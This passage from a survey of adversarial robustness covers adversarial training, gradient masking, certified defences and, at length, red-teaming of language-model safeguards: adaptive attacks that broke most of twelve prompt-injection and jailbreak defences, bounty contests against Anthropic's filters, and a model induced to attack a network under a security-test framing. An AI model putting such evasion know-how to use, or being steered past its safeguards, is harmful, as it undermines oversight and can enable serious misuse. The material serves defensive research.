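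Monitoring can still provide much better grounds for closing an account than one suspicious picture. Suppose a monitor has a false positive rate of 0.1% and a service closes an account after ten flags. An honest user who sends 1,000 unrelated pictures gets one flag on average and, if false alarms are independent, has about a one in nine million chance of getting ten or more. An attacker who doesn't try to evade Blacklight on CIFAR-10 would usually reach ten flags within about 20 queries, or a few dozen with the boundary walk, long before a typical attack succeeds. But a security camera sends nearly identical frames and could collect ten false alarms within seconds, so the service would need to check what kind of pictures an account was sending before closing it.

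## Tests of patching by training on known attacks

Adversarial training tries to remove a classifier's weakness by training it on adversarial examples with their correct labels, whereas detectors and monitors leave the weakness in place and try to keep attackers from using it. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, call adversarial training the most prevalent defence, but note that it often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and takes more computation.

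### Training against the worst perturbation

Mądry and colleagues described the task as two searches, one inside the other:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + d, y) ],

where θ is the list of weights and J is the loss. The inner search does the attacker's work, looking for the perturbation within the budget that makes the loss on each picture as large as possible. The outer search adjusts the weights to keep that worst loss small. If the worst loss on a picture is small enough, no perturbation within the budget can change the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. A developer who trains on a fixed list of attacks gets no such assurance about attacks missing from the list.

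Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with PGD. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give typical settings for CIFAR-10. One training step goes roughly as follows:

1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 pictures with their correct labels.
2. With the weights fixed, attack each picture with ten PGD steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.
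3. Run the network on the altered pictures and compute the loss for the original labels.
4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) writes the change to the weights as

θ(next) = θ − λ · average of ∇J(θ, x†, y),

where x† is an altered picture, λ is a small step size, and the gradient is with respect to the weights. The developer then makes new adversarial examples for the changed network, so the training never relies on a fixed collection of attacks.

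The earlier example with cats' ears and fur texture shows what such a step does. A cat has an ear-shape value of 1 and a texture value of 0.2, and the attacker can shift either by 0.5. Suppose that the model adds the two values, giving each a weight of 1, and answers "cat" if the total is positive. With a common loss, log(1 + e^(−total)), and λ = 1, one step on this picture gives:

| | Ear shape | Texture | New ear weight | New texture weight |
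|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 0.2 | 1.23 | 1.05 |
| Adversarial training | 0.5 | −0.3 | 1.23 | 0.86 |

Ordinary training strengthens both weights. Adversarial training gradually pushes the texture weight towards zero, because the attacker can make a cat's texture look like a dog's. The model then loses whatever help texture gave it on unaltered pictures.

Danskin's theorem justifies the way adversarial training updates the weights, because it shows that the gradient computed at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth network and an exact search for that perturbation, and neither assumption holds here. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily during training.

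Robustness depends heavily on the strength of the inner search. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step examples with a large budget, the networks classified those examples correctly but had no robustness against PGD. Network size also matters. Small networks that were accurate after ordinary training put every picture in the same class when trained against PGD. The best CIFAR-10 network, ten times wider than the standard design, classified 87.3% of ordinary photographs correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. It classified 64.2% correctly when the attacker made the examples on a separately trained copy.

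### What the repair costs

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Faster methods exist, but they can fail without warning. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes one whose networks lost their robustness in half of the runs. A safeguard prevented this in all four runs tested, and the resulting CIFAR-10 networks averaged 50.45% robust accuracy. Only a multi-step method scored higher in the comparison, and it took several times as much computation. Faster methods have even more trouble with larger perturbations. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one such method scored 40% for perturbations of 8/255 and 0% for 16/255, while ordinary PGD training scored 47% and 22%.

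The loss of ordinary accuracy is easy to overlook because designers rarely report how well the same network would have done without adversarial training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) made this comparison for 184 published robust networks. Those built to resist L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than their ordinary counterparts. The average loss was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. For about half of the networks, Bunzel had no figure for the exact design and used a related one, so the gaps for individual networks are approximate.

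Customers face the lower accuracy on every input, but they benefit from the added robustness only under attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 6.3% of ordinary photographs, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary classifier Bunzel found. Some of that difference comes from the networks' designs, but a business that chose the robust network would still get about twelve times as many mistakes on such photographs.

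### How far robust accuracy has risen

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended networks with AutoAttack and records any better attack that researchers later find. These entries trace the progress on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255:

| Year of publication | Training data | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | standard | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | standard, with a revised loss | 84.92% | 53.08% |
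| 2019 | extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated pictures | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated pictures | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The first row is the network of Mądry and colleagues, which scores slightly lower here than in their own tests because AutoAttack is stronger. The last row is the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, which still led the leaderboard in April 2026. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey from October of that year, also gives about 74% as the best result. Robust accuracy rose by 22 points in the first three years, by eight in the next four, and not at all on this benchmark since. Researchers are still refining the recipe. For instance, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) keeps the ten-step inner attack but uses the image generator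 both to supply pictures and to guide what the classifier learns.

Unlike most claims about detectors, these gains have survived years of attacks by people who knew exactly how the networks worked. Salvatore and colleagues measured the regions of input space that each network classifies as a cat, and found that these networks also differ from ordinary ones there. But the networks still misclassify about a quarter of the pictures under attack, even though the task is easy, with ten classes, and the defender knows the limit on the attack in advance.

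Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computing would close the gap. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated pictures, and fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results, two of which depend on the quality of the pictures. A larger network shrinks the first term and more pictures shrink the second, but E remains no matter how large both become. The fit predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors then in use. The record network took about 10^21, a billion times fewer. An extrapolation this long could easily be wrong, and a better training method would change the curve, but the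 estimate shows that scaling up the present method is not a practical repair.

They also showed people some of the altered pictures that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimated that people would score about 90% on the whole attacked test set, because the perturbation had changed about one picture in ten so much that its original label no longer fitted. For example, people who saw one altered horse did not recognize it as a horse. If the estimate is right, more than a third of the network's remaining errors are on pictures that people also misread. The network should then be compared with a human score of about 90% instead of 100%, which leaves a gap of 16 points.

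### Attacks left out of training

A network that resists changes of 8/255 to every pixel has learned to resist one kind of attacker. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) calls an attacker "unforeseen" if it can use every perturbation the developer trained against and others as well. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tested several ways of extending the set of perturbations. One uses the L1 distance, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Their L1 budget for colour photographs was about 7.8, enough to change seven values from 0 to 1. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 4/255 gives an L1 distance of 48, about six times that budget.

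They trained networks against one kind of attack and tested them against others. The L∞ budget was 0.3 for digits and 4/255 for colour photographs, half the RobustBench limit. In the last column, the attacker may choose whichever kind works on each picture:

| Pictures | Trained against | L∞ | L1 | L2 | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | nothing | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
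| Digits | L∞ | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| Digits | L1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| Digits | L2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| Digits | worst of all three | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |
| Colour | nothing | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested | 0.0% |
| Colour | L∞ | 71.0% | 16.4% | not tested | 16.4% |
| Colour | L1 | 53.4% | 66.2% | not tested | 53.1% |
| Colour | worst of both | 65.7% | 62.5% | not tested | 61.1% |

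Training digit networks on L∞ attacks gave them essentially no protection against L1 attacks. Protection sometimes carries over much better. L1 training on colour photographs also produced 53.4% robust accuracy against L∞ attacks, and digit networks trained on L1 or L2 attacks each resisted the other attack fairly well. Nobody could have predicted these differences from the score on the trained attack alone.

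L∞ training also gives little protection against an attack that rotates a picture by up to 30 degrees and shifts it by up to three pixels. The L∞-trained colour network kept about 9% accuracy against this attack, compared with 5.9% for an undefended one. Training on rotations raised accuracy to about 83% but left the network with 0% against L∞ attacks.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that some conflicts of this kind are unavoidable on a simple artificial task. Each input has one strong feature, which is usually +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and thousands of weak features that lean very slightly towards the correct class. An L∞ attacker can't change the strong feature much but can reverse the lean of all the weak ones. An L1 attacker can reverse the strong feature but can't afford to change thousands of others. Now compare two attacked inputs:

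- a positive input after the L∞ attack, with a positive strong feature and negative weak ones;
- a negative input after the L1 attack, with a positive strong feature and negative weak ones.

The two look exactly alike, so any answer is wrong for one of them. A model's accuracies against these two attacks therefore add up to 100%, and their average can't exceed 50%. This limit need not apply to photographs. The colour network trained on both kinds of attack reached 61.1%, only about five points below the 66.2% that would have been possible with no conflict.

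Combined training also takes more computation as the number of attack types grows, and an attacker can weaken it by mixing them. Tramèr and Boneh tried a partial rotation followed by a weaker L∞ perturbation on a network trained against both. The network's accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one type and 56.0% when the attacker mixed them. On images of digits, the same mix lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%.

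In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a set of attacks on ImageNet that includes four new types. They found that the defences of the time gave little protection against attacks they had not been trained on. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench under several distance measures. The networks' worst-case robust accuracy across these measures was on average 23.5 percentage points lower than under a single measure, so even well-ranked networks lose much of their protection when the attacker can choose the measure.

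### Repairs that only hid the gradient

The digit network trained against L∞ attacks seemed at first to resist L2 attacks as well. Under an L2 budget of 2, its accuracy was 78.1% against PGD but 14.0% against the boundary attack of Brendel and colleagues, which uses only the network's predictions. An attacker who can compute gradients should do at least as well as one who can't, so this result shows that something was wrong with the gradient.

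Tramèr and Boneh found the cause in the network's first layer, which had learned to respond strongly only to pixels brighter than 0.3. Most of a digit image is black background, and an L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't push a black pixel past that threshold. An L2 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn four black pixels white, but the slope of the response is zero until a pixel crosses the threshold, so PGD can't use it to choose which four to change. Mądry and colleagues had tested their own digit network with PGD and reported good L2 resistance, but later attacks that avoided this problem showed that it had little or none.

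Researchers call this effect gradient masking. *REGroup* (2020) lists three forms: the gradient shrinks almost to nothing, a step such as rounding removes it, or randomness changes it from one run to the next. In each case the adversarial examples still exist, and only the usual way of finding them fails.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, showed how common the problem was. According to *MUTEN* (2021), seven of nine defences at a leading conference that year relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues got past six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. One of their methods works on a defence that rounds each colour value before classifying the picture. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker runs the real defence forwards but computes the gradient as if the rounding step were absent. The resulting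 gradient is approximate but points in a useful direction. Against defences that use randomness, they averaged the gradient over many runs.

RobustBench shows what happens when designers add such a component to a network that is already robust. MeanSparse removes small variations in a trained network's internal activity, and another add-on inserts a block of layers defined by a differential equation. The last row comes from the RobustBench table for CIFAR-100:

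| Add-on | Original network | With add-on, AutoAttack | With add-on, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the 2024 record network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Differential equation on a 2021 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on a CIFAR-100 network | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Each add-on seemed to raise robust accuracy, but a better attack showed that the modified network was slightly less robust than the original. Bunzel ranked networks only by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack and therefore lists MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 network.

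A 2024 defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" shows the classifier noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from different layers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that its randomness and its way of combining predictions severely masked the gradient. Standard adaptive attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255 cut its robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. In an earlier version of their report, a bug had made the perturbations ten times larger than the budget allowed, which shows that claims to have broken a defence need checking as much as the defence does.

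One simple test for masking is to remove the limit on the perturbation. As with the speech detector, the attack should then always succeed. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for paper ballots, one network kept 16% accuracy against an iterative attack with no effective limit, so the researchers concluded that the attack was failing. Designers can't rule out masking by avoiding rounding and randomness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports severe masking in networks built entirely from smooth operations.

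### Guarantees from added noise

A certified defence avoids the dispute over which attack is strongest, because it comes with a proof. The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The defender makes many copies of the input, adds random bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ (sigma) to every value, and returns the label that the network gives most often. If that label has probability p, no perturbation with an L2 size below

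R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius R is about 0.58.

The proof considers the worst network that would still answer "cat" on 99% of the noisy copies. For that network, a straight boundary separates the "cat" region from the rest, 2.33 standard deviations from the original picture. If an attacker moves the picture 0.25 (one standard deviation) towards the boundary, the boundary is 1.33 standard deviations away, and the network still labels 91% of the copies "cat". After a move of 0.58, the share falls to 50%, and another label could win. No other arrangement of the "cat" region lets the share fall faster, so the guarantee holds for any network and any attack method, including those not yet invented.

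If the attacker spreads the change evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, the guaranteed L2 radius of 0.58 allows a change of 2.7 brightness levels per colour value, a third of the usual L∞ budget. On an ImageNet picture, it allows less than half a level. Changing a single colour value from its minimum to its maximum gives an L2 distance of 1, which is outside the guarantee, so a small sticker easily exceeds the radius.

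The defender also has to estimate p by sampling. If the network gives 1,000 noisy copies the same label, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius rises to 0.95, so a hundred times as much computation extends it by about half. More noise would extend it further but would make the picture harder for the network to recognise. The guarantee also applies to whatever label the system gives, even a wrong one.

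Other methods prove robustness by limiting how fast a network's scores can change. If no label's score can change by more than 1 when the picture moves a distance of 1, a lead of 1.2 over every rival can't disappear within a distance of 0.6. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that generated training pictures also add up to 8 points of certified accuracy to these networks, with diminishing returns. For L∞ attacks at 8/255, RobustBench lists a network from 2020 with a proof covering 32.24% of CIFAR-10 and an ordinary accuracy of only 44.73%. Certified networks have improved since then, but the second figure gives some idea of how much ordinary accuracy a network can lose when the proof must cover large changes to the picture.

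### Letting a model compute for longer

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tried a repair that involves no new training. They gave two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more time to reason before answering, and attacked them in several ways. In many tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models did more computing. The researchers had not trained the models on these attacks or told them which to expect, so this is some of the best evidence that one measure can help against several kinds of attack. The result also fits the theorem of Gluch and colleagues that computing after a question arrives can protect a defender on at least one task.

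More reasoning helped when the model had a clear task, such as arithmetic, and could check its answer against that task. It helped less reliably with requests for harmful information, where the rules were ambiguous about what the model should refuse. A model can reason at length about an ambiguous rule and still reach the answer the attacker wants.

Attackers can also target a model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues describe attacks that make a model reason less than it should, and cases in which a model spends a long time on unproductive reasoning. Their results come from models released in 2024 and the attacks they tried, so an attack success rate near zero doesn't guarantee the same result for other models or attacks. The defense also uses extra computing on every request, because the defender can't tell in advance which ones are attacks.

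## Contests and expert testing of language-model safeguards

Developers protect language models with instructions, extra training and filters. They test these safeguards by red teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers. Because no perturbation budget limits the attacker, nobody can search every possible text, so the results depend heavily on who attacks and for how long.

### Why people find attacks that programs miss

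Testers judge a jailbreak by whether the reply breaches the developer's policy and, usually, whether it is detailed enough to be useful. They often leave this judgement to another language model, which an attack can also fool. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) checked their successful attacks by hand because an attacking program had learned to raise its score without achieving its goal.

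Attack text is hard to find automatically, because a small change in wording can alter the reply in ways the gradient does not predict. The best-known gradient attack on language models uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to find a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). A person can read a refusal, guess what caused it and try a different approach. Nasr and colleagues therefore argue that language-model defences need the kind of testing common in ordinary computer security, where experts use automated tools but design the attack themselves.

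### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections:

- three add wording to the model's instructions, for instance by marking which text to trust or by repeating the user's request;
- three train the model on known attacks;
- four use a separate filter to look for attacks;
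- two run a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

The researchers used four kinds of attacker. One program followed gradients, and another was a language model that they trained by rewarding it for successful attacks. A third program kept a pool of earlier attempts and had a language model rewrite the promising ones, using up to 800 queries. The fourth kind was human, with over 500 people taking part in a contest. For each defence, the researchers chose the attackers they thought most likely to succeed.

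The attack success rate reached about 90% or more against ten of the twelve defences, most of which had been reported to have rates near zero. The filter PIGuard did better, at 71%. Against the twelfth defence, attackers could make the model do their task instead of the user's, with over 80% accuracy.

Eight of the defences faced the search program on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which a model reads messages and acts on a user's behalf. The attacker plants text that should make the model do something the user never asked for. The results for seven of them, all protecting Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were:

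| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of search | Median queries to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the request) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
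| MELON (hidden check) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard stopped the most attacks, but it also nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks the model completed. Even against PIGuard, the searches that succeeded took a median of only 46 queries.

The researchers assumed an attacker with large computing resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They warned against ranking the twelve defences by success rate, since they mostly followed each defence's original test and those tests differ. The table is a fairer comparison because it covers one model and one set of tasks, except that it omits some tasks for Protect AI.

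The tests of these twelve defences did not include systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text. The attack would have failed against such systems in most of the test scenarios, because planted text can't change a plan that is already fixed. These systems can do fewer kinds of work, but they show that the result for the twelve defences does not extend to every possible design.

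### What a fixed set of attacks measures

The largest contrast in these tests is for Spotlighting, which let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks but 99% of the adaptive ones on the same model. That model, MetaSecAlign, is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that its developers had already trained to resist prompt injection. The results with and without Spotlighting were:

| Model | Fixed attack, without | Fixed attack, with | Search, without | Search, with |
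|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 1% | 96% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 | 35% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% |

The 1% is mostly due to the model, which resisted 95% of the fixed attacks without Spotlighting. In the last row, GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, resisted every fixed attack with no added defence, so even a defence that did nothing would have scored a perfect 0%. The search still succeeded 75% of the time.

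A fixed test set measures only whether a system blocks already published texts. Developers can train on those texts, so a good score is weak evidence that the system can stop an attacker who adapts after failed attempts.

Spotlighting seems to have helped GPT-5 Mini against the search. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search would overcome the defense, but they did not run one. They also note that results vary a lot between runs, so the drop from 75% to 47% may be partly luck.

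### People against programs

Participants beat all 40 challenges in the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. They wrote text for an attacker to plant, then watched the model's reasoning and actions to see whether the text worked.

People and the search program both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the program succeeded in 69%. However, hundreds of people could try each scenario, and the program had only one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 alone, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program. Contests are powerful partly because many people try different ideas and only one of them has to succeed.

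The share of submissions that succeeded is much harder to interpret. For Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, it fell from 11.1% to 0.4% when the organisers added MELON. For the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when they added PromptGuard. PromptGuard is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Shorter texts earned more points, so people who had found a winning text probably submitted many shortened versions, and each counted as another success.

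### Anthropic's filters

The evidence for patching comes mainly from companies that keep improving the safeguards on their own models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters are two language models, one that checks what the user writes and one that checks the reply as it is produced. Their training examples come from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a constitution. A language model generates requests and replies for each topic, and Anthropic varies them by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting them in known jailbreak styles. To cover a new threat, the developer can change the list and retrain the filters.

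The filters are designed to stop universal jailbreaks, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for one and offered up to $15,000 for each report. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They had to get ten questions answered, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

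None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. Some of the best scores came from weaknesses in the grading, such as one that let very long replies collect points through volume alone. One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a programming error that let the model continue for up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged its reply. Unlike most weaknesses in this field, that error could be fixed like any other software bug.

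The prototype achieved this result by refusing about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot service, which made it unfit for commercial use. An improved version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. In an automated test, the improved version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version that covered chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did so in the next two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

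The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from a grading program whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have investigated users who kept triggering the filters and retrained them on what it found.

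### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, looked for weaknesses in the 2025 design and found that checking questions and replies separately was one of them. A reply can look harmless until someone reads it next to the question. They replaced the two filters with one that examines the whole exchange, then made the system cheaper in two further steps. Testers attacked each version, this time with eight questions, and a break counted as "high-risk" if it answered more than five of them in at least half the detail:

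| System | Testers' queries | High-risk breaks | Breaks that answered all eight | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for the exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

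The last system starts with a probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal activity. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses what the model has already computed. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate filter, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to refuse. The probe can therefore raise many false alarms without turning away many honest users. This helps when attacks are rare, a condition that makes most single detectors impractical.

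Testers spent about 1,736 hours on this system, and the one high-risk break took 30 hours to find. A single break is weak evidence of how often breaks occur. If the last system were as easy to break as the first, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The comparison is also imperfect because the questions, the rewards and the protected models changed between some of the tests. The fall in refusals and computing overhead is much better established than the gain in robustness.

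Breaking the filters also tends to make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the methods that had worked against the separate filters to a test of difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. This difference suggests that attackers might find a method that reduces accuracy less.

Simon Willison criticized defining success as a universal jailbreak, arguing on his weblog that a method that answers only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose the stricter standard because making such a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6%. But attackers can retry a failed step or look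 for the answer elsewhere, and a partial jailbreak is enough for a harm that needs only one answer.

### Blocking a family of attacks from one example

A developer can also accept that some attacks will succeed and try to block each new kind soon after it appears. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this with six jailbreak strategies and three language models:

1. The developer finds one successful example of each strategy in the service's records.
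2. A language model writes about 1,000 imitations of each strategy, aimed at different harmful requests.
3. The developer trains an input filter on these imitations and on ordinary requests.
4. Testers try new attacks, some using the same strategies and others using variants that the filter has never seen.

This cut the success rate more than 240-fold for the original strategies and more than 15-fold for the variants, with only a small rise in refusals of ordinary requests. Using the imitations lowered the average success rate across both groups from 12% to about 1.3%. Another method, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules, also worked well on the original strategies but much less well on the variants.

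These results differ from those of Nasr and colleagues, who defeated all three defences that relied on training against known attacks, including Circuit Breakers, which failed every time. Their attackers could respond to the finished defence, whereas the researchers in the 2024 study chose the variants in advance, so no attacker studied the new filter and adapted to it. Peng and colleagues measured only one round of attack and response, and they acknowledge that someone who knew how the response worked might design attacks around it. On a live service, the developer could then respond again, and the outcome would depend on whether attackers or defenders completed each round faster and at lower cost.

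Rapid response also requires the developer to notice the first successful attack. The experiment was based on the assumption that a slower check could recognise a jailbreak after the model had replied. Relying on such a check is reasonable when one failure does little harm or when an attacker needs many conversations, but it offers little protection when a single reply can cause a disaster or when attackers keep a method secret until they need it.

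### How many expert hours a break takes

The best independent figures on the effort needed to break safeguards come from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first, using a publicly known weakness. Finding one in the second took more than seven hours and required a new method. The Institute expects a beginner to take far longer.

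The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. That figure compares only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended subjects. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on other systems released at about the same time. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the Institute, gives times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

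More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Differences in scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks from a public contest. The UK AI Security Institute attributes most of the variation to how much effort companies put into their defences. When anyone can download a model's weights, users can switch off its filters and cheaply remove its trained refusals, and the developer can't patch copies already on other people's computers.

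Reports from 2026 show the same unevenness. In May, The Indian Express reported that researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 systems by changing the literary style of their requests. Matt Fredrikson, who runs a company that tests AI systems, told the newspaper that "determined individuals can bypass them, sometimes without significant effort". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that its protections have several layers and that getting past one does not defeat the others.

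### Whether a break exists and what it costs

Nasr and colleagues asked whether a determined attacker could break a defence at all, while Anthropic and the Institute measured how much work it took. A system can have a break that very few people would ever find. Suppose that every query to Anthropic's 2026 system had the same chance, 1 in 198,000, of revealing a high-risk break. The chance of finding at least one in n queries would be

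1 − (1 − 1/198,000)ⁿ.

| Queries | Chance of finding a break |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 4.9% |
| 198,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.4% |

A casual user would then almost never break the same system, but someone with a million tries almost certainly would. In practice, some queries are more likely to work than others, so an expert might need far fewer. Still, a large number of blocked requests gives a service time to notice the attacker and close the account, as it can with repeated probing of an image classifier. In the Institute's view, strong safeguards on the most capable models also give governments and companies time to prepare before cheaper, unprotected models can do the same things.

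The two groups also tested different defences, and Nasr and colleagues did not test Anthropic's filters. Most of the defences they ran on AgentDojo failed after only a few dozen queries. They also counted a prompt injection as successful if it caused one unauthorised action, whereas a universal jailbreak has to produce many detailed answers. The favourable results for Anthropic's filters therefore don't show that similar filters would protect an assistant that reads e-mail from strangers.

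### What the attackers in a contest leave out

A contest can end without a winner even when a successful attack exists. If none of 183 equally skilled people succeeds, the true share of such people who could succeed may still be as high as 1.6% (at 95% confidence), or about 160 in 10,000. In the tests of Anthropic's third system, for example, nobody in the paid programme found a method that got answers to all eight questions, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

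Participants also differ from real attackers in what they know and what they want. Participants in the AgentDojo contest could watch the model reason, which someone who plants text on a web page usually can't do. Anthropic paid for any answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's, so testers had little reason to look for anything stronger. Some people who discover jailbreaks keep them secret so that companies won't fix them, and a prize may not persuade them to share.

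Contest organisers choose the target, but real attackers can look for the easiest one. Someone who fails against a well-defended chatbot can switch to a downloadable model with its refusals removed. An attacker may also find a request that the developer has chosen to allow. The Indian Express reports that the security company LayerX got Anthropic's model to attack a computer network by describing the work as a security test. Anthropic had not closed this gap weeks after LayerX reported it. Closing it could also have stopped companies from testing their own networks.

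## Records of attacks on systems in use

Laboratory tests usually assume an attacker who searches methodically for an input that works. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that criminals rarely do this, because simple tricks already get them past the machine-learning systems in use. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public list of harms involving AI, and found no evidence of a real incident that began with an adversarial example. They then asked a security company for records from its phishing detector.

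### Phishing pages that a commercial detector missed

A phishing page imitates a well-known company's website to collect passwords. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe how one commercial detector sorts pages:

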